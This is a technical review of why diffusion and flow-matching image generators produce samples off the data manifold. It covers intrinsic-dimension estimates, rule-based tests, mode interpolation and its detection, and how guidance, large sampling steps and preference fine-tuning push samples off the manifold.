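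The number of training examples limits how low the noise can be when estimating a manifold's dimension. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the FLIPD estimate converges to the true dimension on curved manifolds when the score is exact. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (Seo, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows that FLIPD's bias at a fixed noise level σ is at most of order σ². It also proves that, over a range of noise levels, the best possible squared error from N examples on an n-dimensional manifold is of order 1/(Nσⁿ). With 2,000 examples on a 32-dimensional manifold, and ignoring constants, 1/(Nσⁿ) is above 1 unless σ is at least about 0.8, and at that noise level the bias may be large.

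In one test, Yeats and colleagues used 2,000 points from a 32-dimensional torus, with noise of 0.05 or less. At 0.05, dimension estimates from a transformer were off by 3 to 4 on average, while those from a fully connected network were off by 29 to 31. Memorisation would explain the larger errors. At a training example, the exact training-set score gives a dimension of zero once the noise is much smaller than the gaps between examples, and an estimate of zero would be off by 32. The published errors are absolute, so they are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. Whether or not memorisation occurred in this test, a low measured dimension can mean that a model has memorised its data.

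Researchers also disagree on where to place the cut-off in a spectrum. *Losing dimensions* (2024), which studies memorisation, looks for a sharp bend in the ordered singular values and ignores the first value because it is often unstable. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found the largest drop in the spectrum less robust than the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value.

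Methods that do not use a generative model are no more consistent. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* compares eight of them on 698 images of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position and lighting. The dimension should be 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For the digit 1 in MNIST, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

Nearest-neighbour methods can greatly overestimate the dimension of even a simple shape. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), one such method gave 18.7 for a circle, which has dimension 1, using 500 points in 32 dimensions with added noise of 0.05. On a unit circle, the points would be only 0.013 apart, so the distances between neighbours would mostly reflect the noise. *HomID* (2025) identifies another neglected cause of failure, data being stretched much more in some directions than in others.

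Even a correct dimension would not show that samples lie on the true manifold. Suppose the data lie on the unit circle and a model generates points on a circle of radius 1.1, with a score that points straight toward that wrong circle. Tests of dimension would correctly return one, although every sample would be 0.1 off the manifold. A model could also fill the gaps between separate parts of the data with thin bridges of samples without raising the dimension. Spectra can show that a network pulls samples toward a thin set, but checking that it is the right set requires a test in which the support is known.

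### Tests with a known rule

Researchers can directly calculate the distance from each sample to a synthetic manifold, such as a circle or the rotation matrices used by Shen and colleagues. For more realistic data, they can choose a rule that every training example obeys and check whether generated samples obey it too.

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, designed four sets of simple images, 32 pixels on a side, each with a coarse rule and a precise one:

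- Sun and pole: the shadow falls on the opposite side from the sun. Precisely, the sun's centre, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow lie on one straight line.
- Two rectangles: the nearer one is longer. Precisely, their lengths follow a fixed rule of perspective.
- Two touching circles: they differ in size. Precisely, one radius is √2 times the other.
- Two squares: the lower one is larger. Precisely, its sides are 1.5 times as long.

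A U-Net diffusion model, trained on 2,000 to 4,000 images of each kind, generated 2,000 samples per task. An automatic check marked a sample as invalid if it did not detect all the required objects, then measured the remaining samples.

| Task | Invalid samples | Samples that break the coarse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and pole | 30.2% | 1 |
| Rectangles | 40.5% | 0 |
| Circles | 41.8% | 0 |
| Squares | 24.9% | 0 |

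Only one of the roughly 5,250 valid samples broke a coarse rule, but none of the four models reproduced its precise rule accurately. The model for the circles did worse than the model for the sun and pole. Han and colleagues measured accuracy on the precise rules by fitting a line to the sizes or positions of the objects, so they do not give a violation rate. That would require a tolerance, since almost no sample satisfies an equation exactly. Measuring in pixels adds some error, but the same procedure recovered the rules almost perfectly from the training images. Han and colleagues reached the same conclusion with transformers, 64-pixel images and up to 40,000 training images.

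The success on coarse rules is weaker than it appears because the count excludes invalid samples. Every training image contains all the required objects, so an image missing one is also outside the support. Some invalid samples may only have had colours that the check did not recognise, but if most lacked an object, at least a quarter of each model's samples broke the even simpler rule that all required objects must be present.

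The contrast between coarse and precise rules also has a geometric explanation. A coarse rule is an inequality, so a sample can usually move some distance without breaking it. A precise rule is an equation, which removes a dimension from the data, and almost any displacement in the normal direction breaks it. For example, if the smaller square is 6 pixels wide and the larger one should be 9, an error of one pixel breaks the precise rule, but breaking the coarse rule takes an error of three. Any model with small off-manifold errors would produce this pattern, even if it learned both rules equally well.

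Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the denoising loss. They prove that a two-layer network trained with this loss on simplified data keeps a constant error in the score. However, the theorem shows a limit of the network rather than the loss, because the exact minimiser of the loss for the data distribution generates that distribution, including its precise rules.

The paper also includes images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, two leading text-to-image models at the time, with shadows that do not match the sun's position and reflections that do not match the objects in front of the mirror. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

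Physical laws provide similar tests. In an electrical grid, the power entering each junction must equal the power leaving it. *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) reports that a significant share of a diffusion model's samples for a five-junction grid clearly broke this rule at four junctions unless a correction term steered the sampler. The paper shows the size of the violations in histograms but gives no rate. It also warns against judging a model by its average violation, because even when the average is low, a wide spread can mean that many samples have large violations.

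The training data may also break a rule. *TabSCM* (2026), which generates tabular data, checks whether each pair of coordinates lies in California. In the real training data, 2.24% of the pairs did not, which the paper attributes to taking the state boundary from a separate source. A model that breaks this rule 2% of the time could therefore be reproducing the data perfectly.

If the real data obey a rule, a clear violation proves that a sample lies outside the support, but a sample that passes may still be wrong in ways the test does not detect. Like any test of off-manifold error, rule tests also do not measure how much of the support the model covers.

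### Proxies for photographs

No equation describes the set of realistic photographs, so researchers estimate how far samples are from it by comparing them with real images. Because pixel distances correspond poorly to visible differences, they usually run the images through a trained network and compare the features it computes. Two common measures are precision and recall. For precision, they draw a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour, and calculate the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. A low share suggests off-manifold errors. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images, and a low value suggests poor coverage.

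These measures can't detect errors smaller than the balls' radius. For example, 100 real points could be evenly spaced on the unit circle and 100 generated points on a circle of radius 1.1. With k = 3, each real point's ball has a radius of 0.126, large enough to include the nearest generated points. Precision and recall are both 100%, although every generated point is 0.1 off the manifold. In higher dimensions, the gaps between real points are larger, so the balls are too. Exact copies of the training images would also get 100% on both measures.

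FID has a similar weakness because it compares only the means and covariances of the features, which many different distributions share. Han and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians to show that samples can have a low FID even when the relationship between their features is wrong.

A denoiser gives a more direct estimate of an image's distance from the manifold, because at low noise the change it makes to the image approximates the displacement. But this is the distance to the manifold that the denoiser has learned. If the same network generated the image, the estimate would be almost zero even if the learned manifold were in the wrong place. A separately trained denoiser would give a better estimate, though it might share the same errors if it learned from the same data.

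## Samples that fall between separate parts of the data

When the data come in separate pieces, a model can generate samples in the empty space between them. Such a sample may be far from every real example, and it often combines features that never occur together. Images of six-fingered hands may be one case.

### Two data points

In the earlier example with equally likely data at −1 and +1, the exact denoiser is tanh(x/σ²), whose slope at the midpoint is 1/σ², or 100 at σ = 0.1. At that noise level, it returns a value between −0.9 and 0.9 only if the noisy point is within 0.015 of zero. If a network learns tanh(10x) instead, it returns such values anywhere within 0.15 of zero. For a noisy point at 0.05, the exact denoiser returns 0.9999, while the network returns 0.46, which is in the gap between the two data values. Training at σ = 0.1 does not correct this error, because a noised example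 lands within 0.15 of the midpoint with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

Samples can escape the midpoint even when the denoiser's slope there is gentle, because the sampler applies the network many times. If the slope near the midpoint is fixed at k, a sample's distance from the midpoint under the probability-flow ODE scales as σ^(1 − k), where σ is the noise level. With k = 3, the distance quadruples each time the noise halves, so nearly every sample escapes. With k below 1, the distance shrinks and samples collect at the midpoint.

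A network that outputs the flow-matching velocity has a harder task. At the midpoint, the exact velocity has slope (t/(1 − t)² − 1)/(1 − t), which passes 10 at t = 0.63 and reaches 890 at t = 0.9. Suppose the network matches the exact velocity except that its slope at the midpoint cannot exceed some limit. The table shows which starting points, drawn from a standard Gaussian, then end in the gap.

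| Largest slope | Starting points that end in the gap | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | within 0.11 of the midpoint | 9% |
| 10 | within 0.016 | 1.3% |
| 20 | within 0.00055 | 0.04% |
| 40 | within 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The share of samples trapped between the two data points falls much faster than the slope rises, because a sample's distance from the midpoint grows exponentially with the slope. The trapped samples are spread almost evenly between the two points.

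### Mode interpolation in trained models

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as a sample outside the support of the real data, or in a region of negligible density if the support is the whole space. Mode interpolation produces a hallucination that is a weighted average of two points in the support. Taken literally, the definition would include a sample 0.0001 away from a thin manifold. The paper's experiments identify hallucinations using a cut-off of six standard deviations for Gaussians, and rules or human labels for images.

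The main one-dimensional test used a diffusion model trained on 50,000 points from three Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviation 0.05. In 100 million samples, the true distribution would put about 0.2 beyond the cut-off on average. The model, sampled that many times, put samples throughout the gaps between the Gaussians, with fewer of them farther from the modes. More training data and more sampling steps each reduced the number of samples in the gaps.

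When Aithal and colleagues moved the third mode from 3 to 4, samples in the wider gap became much rarer than in the narrower one. A limit on the network's slope would explain this. For a network that predicts the noise, as theirs does, doubling the distance between two points has the same effect as doubling the slope limit. In the flow-matching example, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 cut the share of trapped samples almost thirtyfold.

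The two-dimensional experiment used 25 Gaussians in a square grid and 100,000 training points. Stray samples appeared between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals. At low noise, the learned score was visibly smoother than the true one between modes. Replacing it with the true score eliminated mode interpolation, which is the paper's best evidence that the learned score causes it.

The evidence from images is less direct. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 images, each with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the model's samples repeated a shape. The researchers attribute the repeats to interpolation in the network's internal features. In a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map of those features, images with two squares fell between images with one square at the top and images with one square at the bottom. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the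 plot is only weak evidence for this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the network treats patches of an image separately, as in Kamb and Ganguli's account, and so completes a square in two places.

They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it generated hands with extra or missing fingers. They regard these hands as analogous to the repeated shapes, but did not test whether the hands lie between separate modes of the data.

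### Whether a smooth score is the cause

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, directly varied the smoothness of the learned score. Either a stronger penalty on the network's weights or a smaller training set made the score smoother and put more samples between one-dimensional modes. Adding a training term that rewards steeper scores cut the share of stray samples from 0.0052% to 0.0027% in one dimension, but only from 1.18% to 1.08% in two dimensions.

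The reductions were larger for images, from 29.5% to 3.0% on shapes and from 23.3% to 5.2% on hands. However, a second comparison in the same paper puts the rate for hands without the extra term at 11.0%. The term also improved FID on both datasets, so it may have improved the models in ways largely unrelated to the gaps.

In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) sharpened the score during sampling, without changing the network, by subtracting a multiple of the score's second derivative. Out of 100,000 samples, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On shape images, the share with repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images stayed at 92%, so sharpening mostly replaced one kind of out-of-support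 image with another. These results support the smooth-score explanation well in one and two dimensions but only partly for images.

Making the score steep everywhere would also have a drawback, because *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) links the same smoothing to new samples between training examples on a manifold.

### Why a continuous map cannot split a Gaussian

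If the slope of a noise-free sampler's velocity field is bounded, the map from noise to samples is continuous, meaning that nearby starting points have nearby endpoints. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) proves that no continuous map can turn a Gaussian into a distribution on two disjoint closed sets. The Gaussian's support is the whole space, which is connected, and a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set. A map that reaches both sets must therefore also send some starting points into the space between them.

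Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate the minimum probability that a model must place in the gap between separate parts of the data. Let K be the steepest slope of the whole map from starting noise to final sample. For data at −1 and +1, their inequality implies that the minimum is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls within 1/K of zero. In the flow-matching example with a slope limit of 10, K is about 64 and the minimum is 1.3%, so that flow places as little probability in the gap as any map of the same steepness can. The minimum does not depend on the number of dimensions.

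A mixture of Gaussians has connected support, so topology allows an exact map, but the map has to be extremely steep. Another result from Salmona and colleagues implies that, for an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the spacing and width used by Aithal and colleagues, the map's Lipschitz constant K must be at least 2.6 × 10²⁰.

Diffusion models can produce steep maps from fairly smooth networks because they apply the network repeatedly. On data with modes at −10 and 10, Salmona and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder put many samples between the modes and a GAN missed parts of the data, while a diffusion model did neither. On a mixture built from two noisy digit images, the diffusion model got the modes' proportions wrong, which they considered a known weakness. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) shows that diffusion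 models can avoid this error on a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians.

Samples in the gaps can matter even when they are rare. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) notes that the thin bridges a flow leaves between modes may represent physically forbidden states, such as a particle inside a potential barrier.

Choosing the mode before sampling avoids the problem, because each mode then has its own map and no single map has to split the Gaussian noise between modes. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025), an unconditional diffusion model fitted grids of Gaussians less well as the number of Gaussians grew from 9 to 900. A model that received the index of the Gaussian fitted even the largest grids well.

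### How far added noise helps

Adding noise during sampling does not remove the limit on continuous maps. Salmona and colleagues point out that a noisy sampler with a finite number of steps is also a continuous map, whose input is the starting noise and all the noise added later. Their bound still applies, with K now measuring the slope with respect to all of these inputs.

Noise helps a sample leave the midpoint. Suppose a sample is exactly halfway between −1 and +1 at σ = 0.5, and the learned score keeps the slope of 12 that is correct at that noise level. The noise-free sampler leaves it there. Under the reverse SDE, the first random step moves it off the midpoint, and the score then amplifies the movement. If the score stayed linear, the final positions would have a spread of about 4, so most samples would leave the gap.

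Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, analyze this effect for mixtures of Gaussians. DDIM is a noise-free sampler, and DDPM is its noisy counterpart. They prove that late in sampling, a noise-free path moves quickly to the line segment between two modes, and that if it arrives close enough to the midpoint, it does not leave before sampling ends. Noise makes ending there exponentially unlikely. In experiments, they placed samples near the midpoint with nine noise-free steps remaining. DDIM left them in the gap much more often than DDPM did, and adding a few noisy steps moved many of them out.

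Ashiq and colleagues dispute that smoothing is the sole cause of mode interpolation, since their theorems use the exact score. But the exact score cannot explain why DDIM leaves more samples in the gaps. With that score, as they acknowledge in a footnote, both samplers have the same distribution at every noise level, so in continuous time they must leave the same tiny share of samples there. In the two-point example, a sample remains in the gap at σ = 0.1 only if it was within about 10⁻²² of the midpoint at σ = 0.5.

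The experiments also show that DDIM's rate stays higher whatever the number of steps, so step size is unlikely to explain it. Most plausibly, samples are near the midpoint so late because of errors in the learned score, and the choice of sampler determines how many of them escape.

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared samplers on images with known object counts. Each shape or everyday object could appear at most once, and every hand had five fingers. The table gives the percentage of generated images with a wrong count and, for hands, the percentage too distorted to count.

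| Sampler | Steps | Shapes | Objects | Hands, wrong count | Hands, too distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free, first-order | 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| Noise-free, first-order | 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| Noise-free, second-order | 100 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Noisy | 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 |

The noisy sampler did best on every dataset, but it also took at least ten times as many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Fu and colleagues report that more steps often make finger counts worse. Much of the increase in wrong counts comes from images that were too distorted to count with fewer steps. Among countable hands, the first-order sampler's error rate rose only from 15.8% with 25 steps to 16.3% with 100.

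Fu and colleagues also replaced the pure Gaussian starting noise with fully noised training images, which keep a faint trace of the originals. On shapes, this lowered the error rate of the 100-step first-order sampler from 2.3% to 1.6% but left the noisy sampler's rate at 0.6%.

### Which assumption of the support theorems fails

Alieva and colleagues' theorems guarantee convergence to the support despite large relative errors in the score, but they assume that one limit on the relative error, below 50% or 100% depending on the theorem, holds at every point and noise level. Samples can still land in the gaps when this assumption fails. The midpoint between −1 and +1 is the medial axis of the data. Near it, a learned denoiser with slope 10 where the correct slope is 100 gives a relative score error of 91%. If the learned slope stays at 10 as the noise falls, the error approaches 100%, so no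 fixed limit below 100% holds. If the learned slope is below 1, the learned score points toward the midpoint and the error exceeds 100%.

Samples can still leave the gap when the assumption is broken. A denoiser with slope 3 also breaks it, yet nearly all samples escape if sampling continues to very low noise. If the velocity slope is bounded, some samples remain in the gap.

Connected data can have the same problem wherever they surround an empty region. The exact denoiser's slope at the centre of a circle is 1/(2σ²), so a smoothed denoiser can leave samples inside the circle. Fewer samples are at risk than with two points on a line, because the probability of starting within a small distance of a point in the plane is proportional to the square of that distance.

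### Detecting samples in the gaps

Aithal and colleagues noticed that the denoiser's prediction of the clean sample stops changing early for valid samples but keeps changing for samples between modes. Their detector measures the variance of this prediction over a chosen range of steps and discards samples whose variance is high.

| Data | Out-of-support samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
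| One-dimensional Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional grid | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from 128 labelled images, 40 with the wrong number of fingers. At these rates, about 10% of the images that pass the filter would still be wrong, compared with 31% before. When errors are rare, most of the samples the filter discards are valid. If 0.25% of one-dimensional samples are in the gaps, as in Chandran and colleagues' test, the filter discards about eight valid samples for each stray one. The range of steps also has to suit the data. Aithal and colleagues used the last steps for Gaussians but a much earlier range for shapes, and they list this choice as a limitation.

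The detector did much worse in tests by Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, 2025). They used a noise-free sampler with 25 steps and searched for good detector settings. Discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance reduced the number of faulty images by 12% and 18% on two sets of shapes and by 9% on hands. Discarding 10% at random would reduce it by about 10%. This may be because a sample near the midpoint hardly moves when the sampler adds no noise, so its predicted clean point hardly changes either. The small number of steps may also have made the variance less informative.

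Variance can also flag samples that turn out well or miss errors in how variables relate. Chandran and colleagues found that a related signal, the second derivative of the score, rose for most faulty shape images but also for some in which an extra shape appeared during generation and later vanished. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that variance-based measures failed to detect errors in the relations between time series.

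*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for instability in space instead, using the model's implied local dimension at the finished sample. The two-point example shows why this could work. At σ = 0.1, the FLIPD formula with the exact score gives a dimension of almost zero at either data point and 100 at the midpoint, even though the space has only one dimension. This method would therefore flag a sample that stays at the midpoint, which the variance filter would miss.

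*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) studies models that predict how a scene changes after an action. It finds that errors are concentrated where training data are sparse and are more likely when predictions from different random seeds disagree, so repeated sampling can help detect them.

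## How guidance, large steps and preference training push samples off the manifold

Even a good denoiser can produce off-manifold samples when users strengthen the effect of a prompt or use fewer sampling steps, or when developers fine-tune the model on human preferences.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with a condition such as a prompt or class label and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

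D̃ = D_c + s(D_c − D_u).

Here D_c and D_u are the conditional and unconditional denoisers, and s is the guidance weight, as in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026). Many other papers report the weight as 1 + s, so a weight of 4 here is 5 in those papers.

Suppose the data are at −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the condition selects +1. The conditional denoiser returns 1 everywhere, and the unconditional one is tanh(x/σ²). With a weight of 4, the guided denoiser is

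5 − 4 tanh(x/σ²).

At x = 1, this equals 1.95 when σ = 1, which is 0.95 beyond the data. It falls to 1.003 when σ = 0.5, so later steps can pull the sample back.

The guided denoiser is not the denoiser of any data distribution, because it falls from 9 on the far left to 1 on the far right. The slope of a true denoiser is the variance of the clean point given the noisy one, divided by σ², so it cannot be negative. The guided field is therefore not the score of any noised distribution either.

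At any single noise level, guidance follows the score of a density proportional to the noised conditional density raised to the power 1 + s, divided by the noised unconditional density raised to the power s. But combining the clean densities in this way and then adding noise generally gives a different density. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) derives the denoiser that would sample the clean combination. This denoiser has an extra term that ordinary guidance omits, involving a Rényi divergence between the conditional and unconditional distributions of the clean point.

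In the two-point example, exact denoisers correct the overshoot. A guided noise-free path that starts at x = 0 and σ = 80 passes through about 3.7 at σ = 2, 2.5 at σ = 1 and 1.8 at σ = 0.5, then ends at 1. Without guidance, the conditional path stays close to 1 throughout this range. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found a similar distortion in a trained model with data near −1 and +1, where large guidance weights pushed the paths away from the origin.

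### How guidance acts in the normal direction

If the conditional and unconditional data lie on the same manifold, the components of their exact scores normal to the manifold nearly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so guidance acts mainly along the manifold. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that, for certain mixtures, stronger guidance concentrates samples at the boundary of the condition's support, which is an on-manifold error.

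The conditional and unconditional outputs of trained networks do not cancel this exactly. Suppose the data lie on the line y = 0, the conditional network returns the correct height, 0, and the unconditional network returns b. With guidance weight s, the guided denoiser returns −sb. If s = 4 and b stays at 0.01 until the end of sampling, the sample ends up 0.04 from the line. *TCFG* (2025) also attributes off-manifold samples to misalignment between the conditional and unconditional scores.

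The same formula shows how guidance can reduce off-manifold error. If the conditional network has error b and the unconditional one has error 2b in the same direction, the guided error is b(1 − s). A weight of s = 1 cancels the error, but s = 4 makes it −3b. This could be one reason moderate guidance improves images and strong guidance damages them. In a toy test on a fractal, *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) found that auto-guidance, which replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the same model, removed off-manifold outliers but also reduced diversity.

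Pfrommer and colleagues study guidance when the unconditional model is much coarser than the conditional one. They represent the conditional data as a mixture of Gaussians and the unconditional model as a single Gaussian, then solve the guided flow exactly. Guidance multiplies each component's distance from the unconditional mean by 1 + s, and also skews the samples toward the point the flow would reach from zero starting noise. Their one-dimensional example has components at −3 and 3 with standard deviation 1, and the unconditional model is a standard Gaussian at 0. By their formula, a typical positive sample at a weight of 4 ends near 13. The example is extreme because the unconditional model gives little probability to the regions where the conditional data lie.

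Signs of both effects appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and a class-conditional ImageNet model. Stronger guidance moved clusters of samples away from the unconditional mean along the predicted directions, but had no net effect along random directions. For prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right, guidance increased the share of the type predicted by the theory, though some variety remained. These tests show where samples move in each model's compressed image space, but not whether they leave the set of realistic images.

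### Measurements at strong guidance

In *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026) compared moderate and strong guidance on three large text-to-image models. They generated 5,000 images per setting from captions in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives their results for ordinary guidance, with guidance weights converted to s. Inception Score is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the images span many classes. Higher saturation means stronger colours.

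| Model | Weight | FID | Inception Score | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 0.506 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14 | 39.2 | 27.2 | 0.583 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 6 | 35.6 | 29.1 | 0.515 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 14 | 52.7 | 21.1 | 0.644 |
| Flux | 1 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 0.391 |
| Flux | 2 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 0.420 |

All three measures worsened with stronger guidance, most for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Oversaturated colour is plausibly an off-manifold error, since few real photographs have it, but FID and Inception Score also depend on how diverse the samples are.

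Esmati and colleagues explain the damage by showing that guidance breaks the continuity equation, which describes how a flow conserves probability as it moves samples. They use "off-manifold drift" to mean any departure from the original model's densities. This definition is too broad to isolate errors normal to the manifold, because guidance that only moved samples along the manifold would also change the densities.

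They also measured the guidance term's divergence, which shows how strongly the term spreads or compresses nearby samples. It rose sharply near the end of sampling, where it should fade if the denoisers are exact and the conditional and unconditional data lie on the same smooth manifold. The rise could mean that a prompt restricts images to fewer dimensions than the unconditional data have, or that the two networks predict fine detail differently.

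Metzer and colleagues calculate the least that any method must distort the conditional distribution to match the condition better. At a weight of 4, the best possible method adds 4 nats of KL divergence for each further nat of log-probability that the model assigns to the condition. In their tests on image models, ordinary guidance did worse than this limit. The divergence combines on-manifold and off-manifold changes, so it does not measure how far samples move in the direction normal to the manifold.

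### Training-free guidance

Training-free guidance steers a model with a separate loss, such as an image classifier's error. Lai and colleagues describe it as adding the gradient of this loss to the unconditional score. Classifiers are usually built for clean images, so many methods compute the loss on the denoiser's output and take its gradient with respect to the noisy sample.

On a flat manifold, an exact denoiser's output does not depend on the sample's height above the manifold, so differentiating the guidance loss through the denoiser gives a gradient with no component normal to the manifold. A trained denoiser only approximates this, so a classifier that responds to unrealistic patterns can still push the sample in a normal direction.

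Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* that the risk of guidance pushing samples off the manifold depends on what the network predicts. If it predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts σ times the prediction from the noisy sample to estimate the clean image, which multiplies any error by σ. At σ = 80, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.8. If the network predicts the flow-matching velocity, the error is multiplied by 1 − t, which is at most 1. If it predicts the clean image, the error is unchanged.

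They tested this with two crossed lines embedded in up to 512 dimensions. They counted a sample as on the manifold if it was no farther from the lines than 95% of real data, so a perfect model would score 95%. With strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples were on the manifold when the network predicted clean data, 21.5% when it predicted velocity and 0.5% when it predicted noise. However, the networks' hidden layers had only 256 units, while the noise predictor had to output 512 independent values, so some of its samples may have been off the lines even without guidance.

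On ImageNet, Lee and Lee guided four pretrained models toward 143 bird species and measured FID against real images of those species. When a separate classifier recognised about 26.6% of the images as the intended species, the FID was 32.9 for a model that predicts clean images, 34.7 for one that predicts velocity and 38.1 for one that predicts noise. They take the gap as evidence of damage to the manifold. But the noise-predicting model had low recall and the highest precision, the measure meant to detect unrealistic images, so its main fault may have been poor coverage.

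Style transfer gives clearer evidence of a failure. Under strong guidance, a classifier assigned 1.5% of the noise-predicting model's images to their original class, down from 89%. At the same nominal strength, the figure for the model that predicts clean images was still about 80%. The models also differ in architecture and in whether they work on pixels or compressed images, so the prediction target may not explain the whole gap.

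### Large steps

Euler's method follows a curved path in straight steps. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error for flow matching. If the velocity along the path changes at a rate of at most M, a single step over the remaining time r misses the endpoint by at most Mr²/2. With N equal steps, the errors add up to about Mr²/(2N), if later steps neither enlarge nor shrink them. Doubling the number of steps then halves the error, and a perfectly straight path needs only one step.

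On a flat manifold, the part of the path normal to the manifold is linear in σ, so even a very large step causes no normal error. On a curved manifold, errors in a tangent direction also push the sample off the manifold. For example, a sample on the unit circle that moves 0.2 in a tangent direction ends 0.02 outside the circle. The denoiser's output also falls further inside the circle when the last step starts from a higher noise level.

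A large step also gives the network inputs unlike those it saw in training. Start with a noised example x = y + σz and a perfect denoiser whose output is D. An Euler step to a lower noise level σ′ gives

D + (σ′/σ)(y − D) + σ′z,

whereas a training input at that level would be y + σ′z. The difference y − D is the detail that the denoiser could not yet predict. If one step halves the noise level, only half of this detail remains, and the network receives an unusually smooth image with the normal amount of noise. With many small steps, the denoiser's output gains detail as the noise falls, which makes up for the loss.

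Guidance makes large steps riskier because it can bend the path. In the two-point example, the unguided conditional path to +1 is straight, so one step lands exactly on the data. With a guidance weight of 4, one step from x = 0 and σ = 80 lands at 5. The table shows where two steps land.

| Noise level between the two steps | Position after the first step | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.81 | 3.04 |
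| 2 | 4.88 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 4.94 | 1.0004 |

In the last row, the exact denoisers recover from the first step's error, but from a position of 4.94 at σ = 1. Only about one in 25,000 noised examples of +1 would exceed that value, so a trained network could easily be wrong there.

Fu and colleagues found that a noise-free sampler produced fewer miscounted shapes and fewer badly distorted hands with 100 steps than with 25. Esmati and colleagues used 40 Euler steps at both guidance strengths. If stronger guidance made the sampling paths more curved, part of the damage in their results may come from using too few steps. Repeating the comparison with more steps would test this.

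### The normal force in preference training

Preference training fine-tunes a finished model on pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. FlowDPO, a version for flow matching, adds noise to both images and measures the network's squared velocity error on each. It then subtracts the error of a frozen copy of the original model. With Δ_w for the preferred image's result and Δ_l for the rejected one's, the loss is

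−log sigmoid(β(Δ_l − Δ_w)).

The network can lower this loss by predicting the preferred image's velocity more accurately or the rejected image's velocity less accurately. Han and colleagues argue that rewarding less accurate predictions pushes samples away from the manifold.

Their theorem is more general than this argument and covers a single small gradient step on any loss. If the step moves a sample's endpoint with a nonzero component normal to the manifold, the sample leaves the manifold for every sufficiently small step size. This is because the sample's normal displacement is proportional to the distance it moves, while a smooth manifold deviates from its tangent plane only in proportion to the square of that distance. The theorem does not show that FlowDPO produces a normal component.

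On a flat manifold, preferred and rejected images have the same correct normal velocity, so preference training would not change a perfectly trained model's normal velocity at first. But this balance is unstable where noised rejected images outnumber preferred ones, because any change in the normal velocity there initially lowers the loss. Fine-tuning would therefore enlarge small normal errors the model already has.

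The parameter β limits this growth because the loss flattens once β(Δ_l − Δ_w) reaches a few units. The rejected image's squared velocity error can therefore grow by several units at β = 1, but by only a few hundredths at β = 100.

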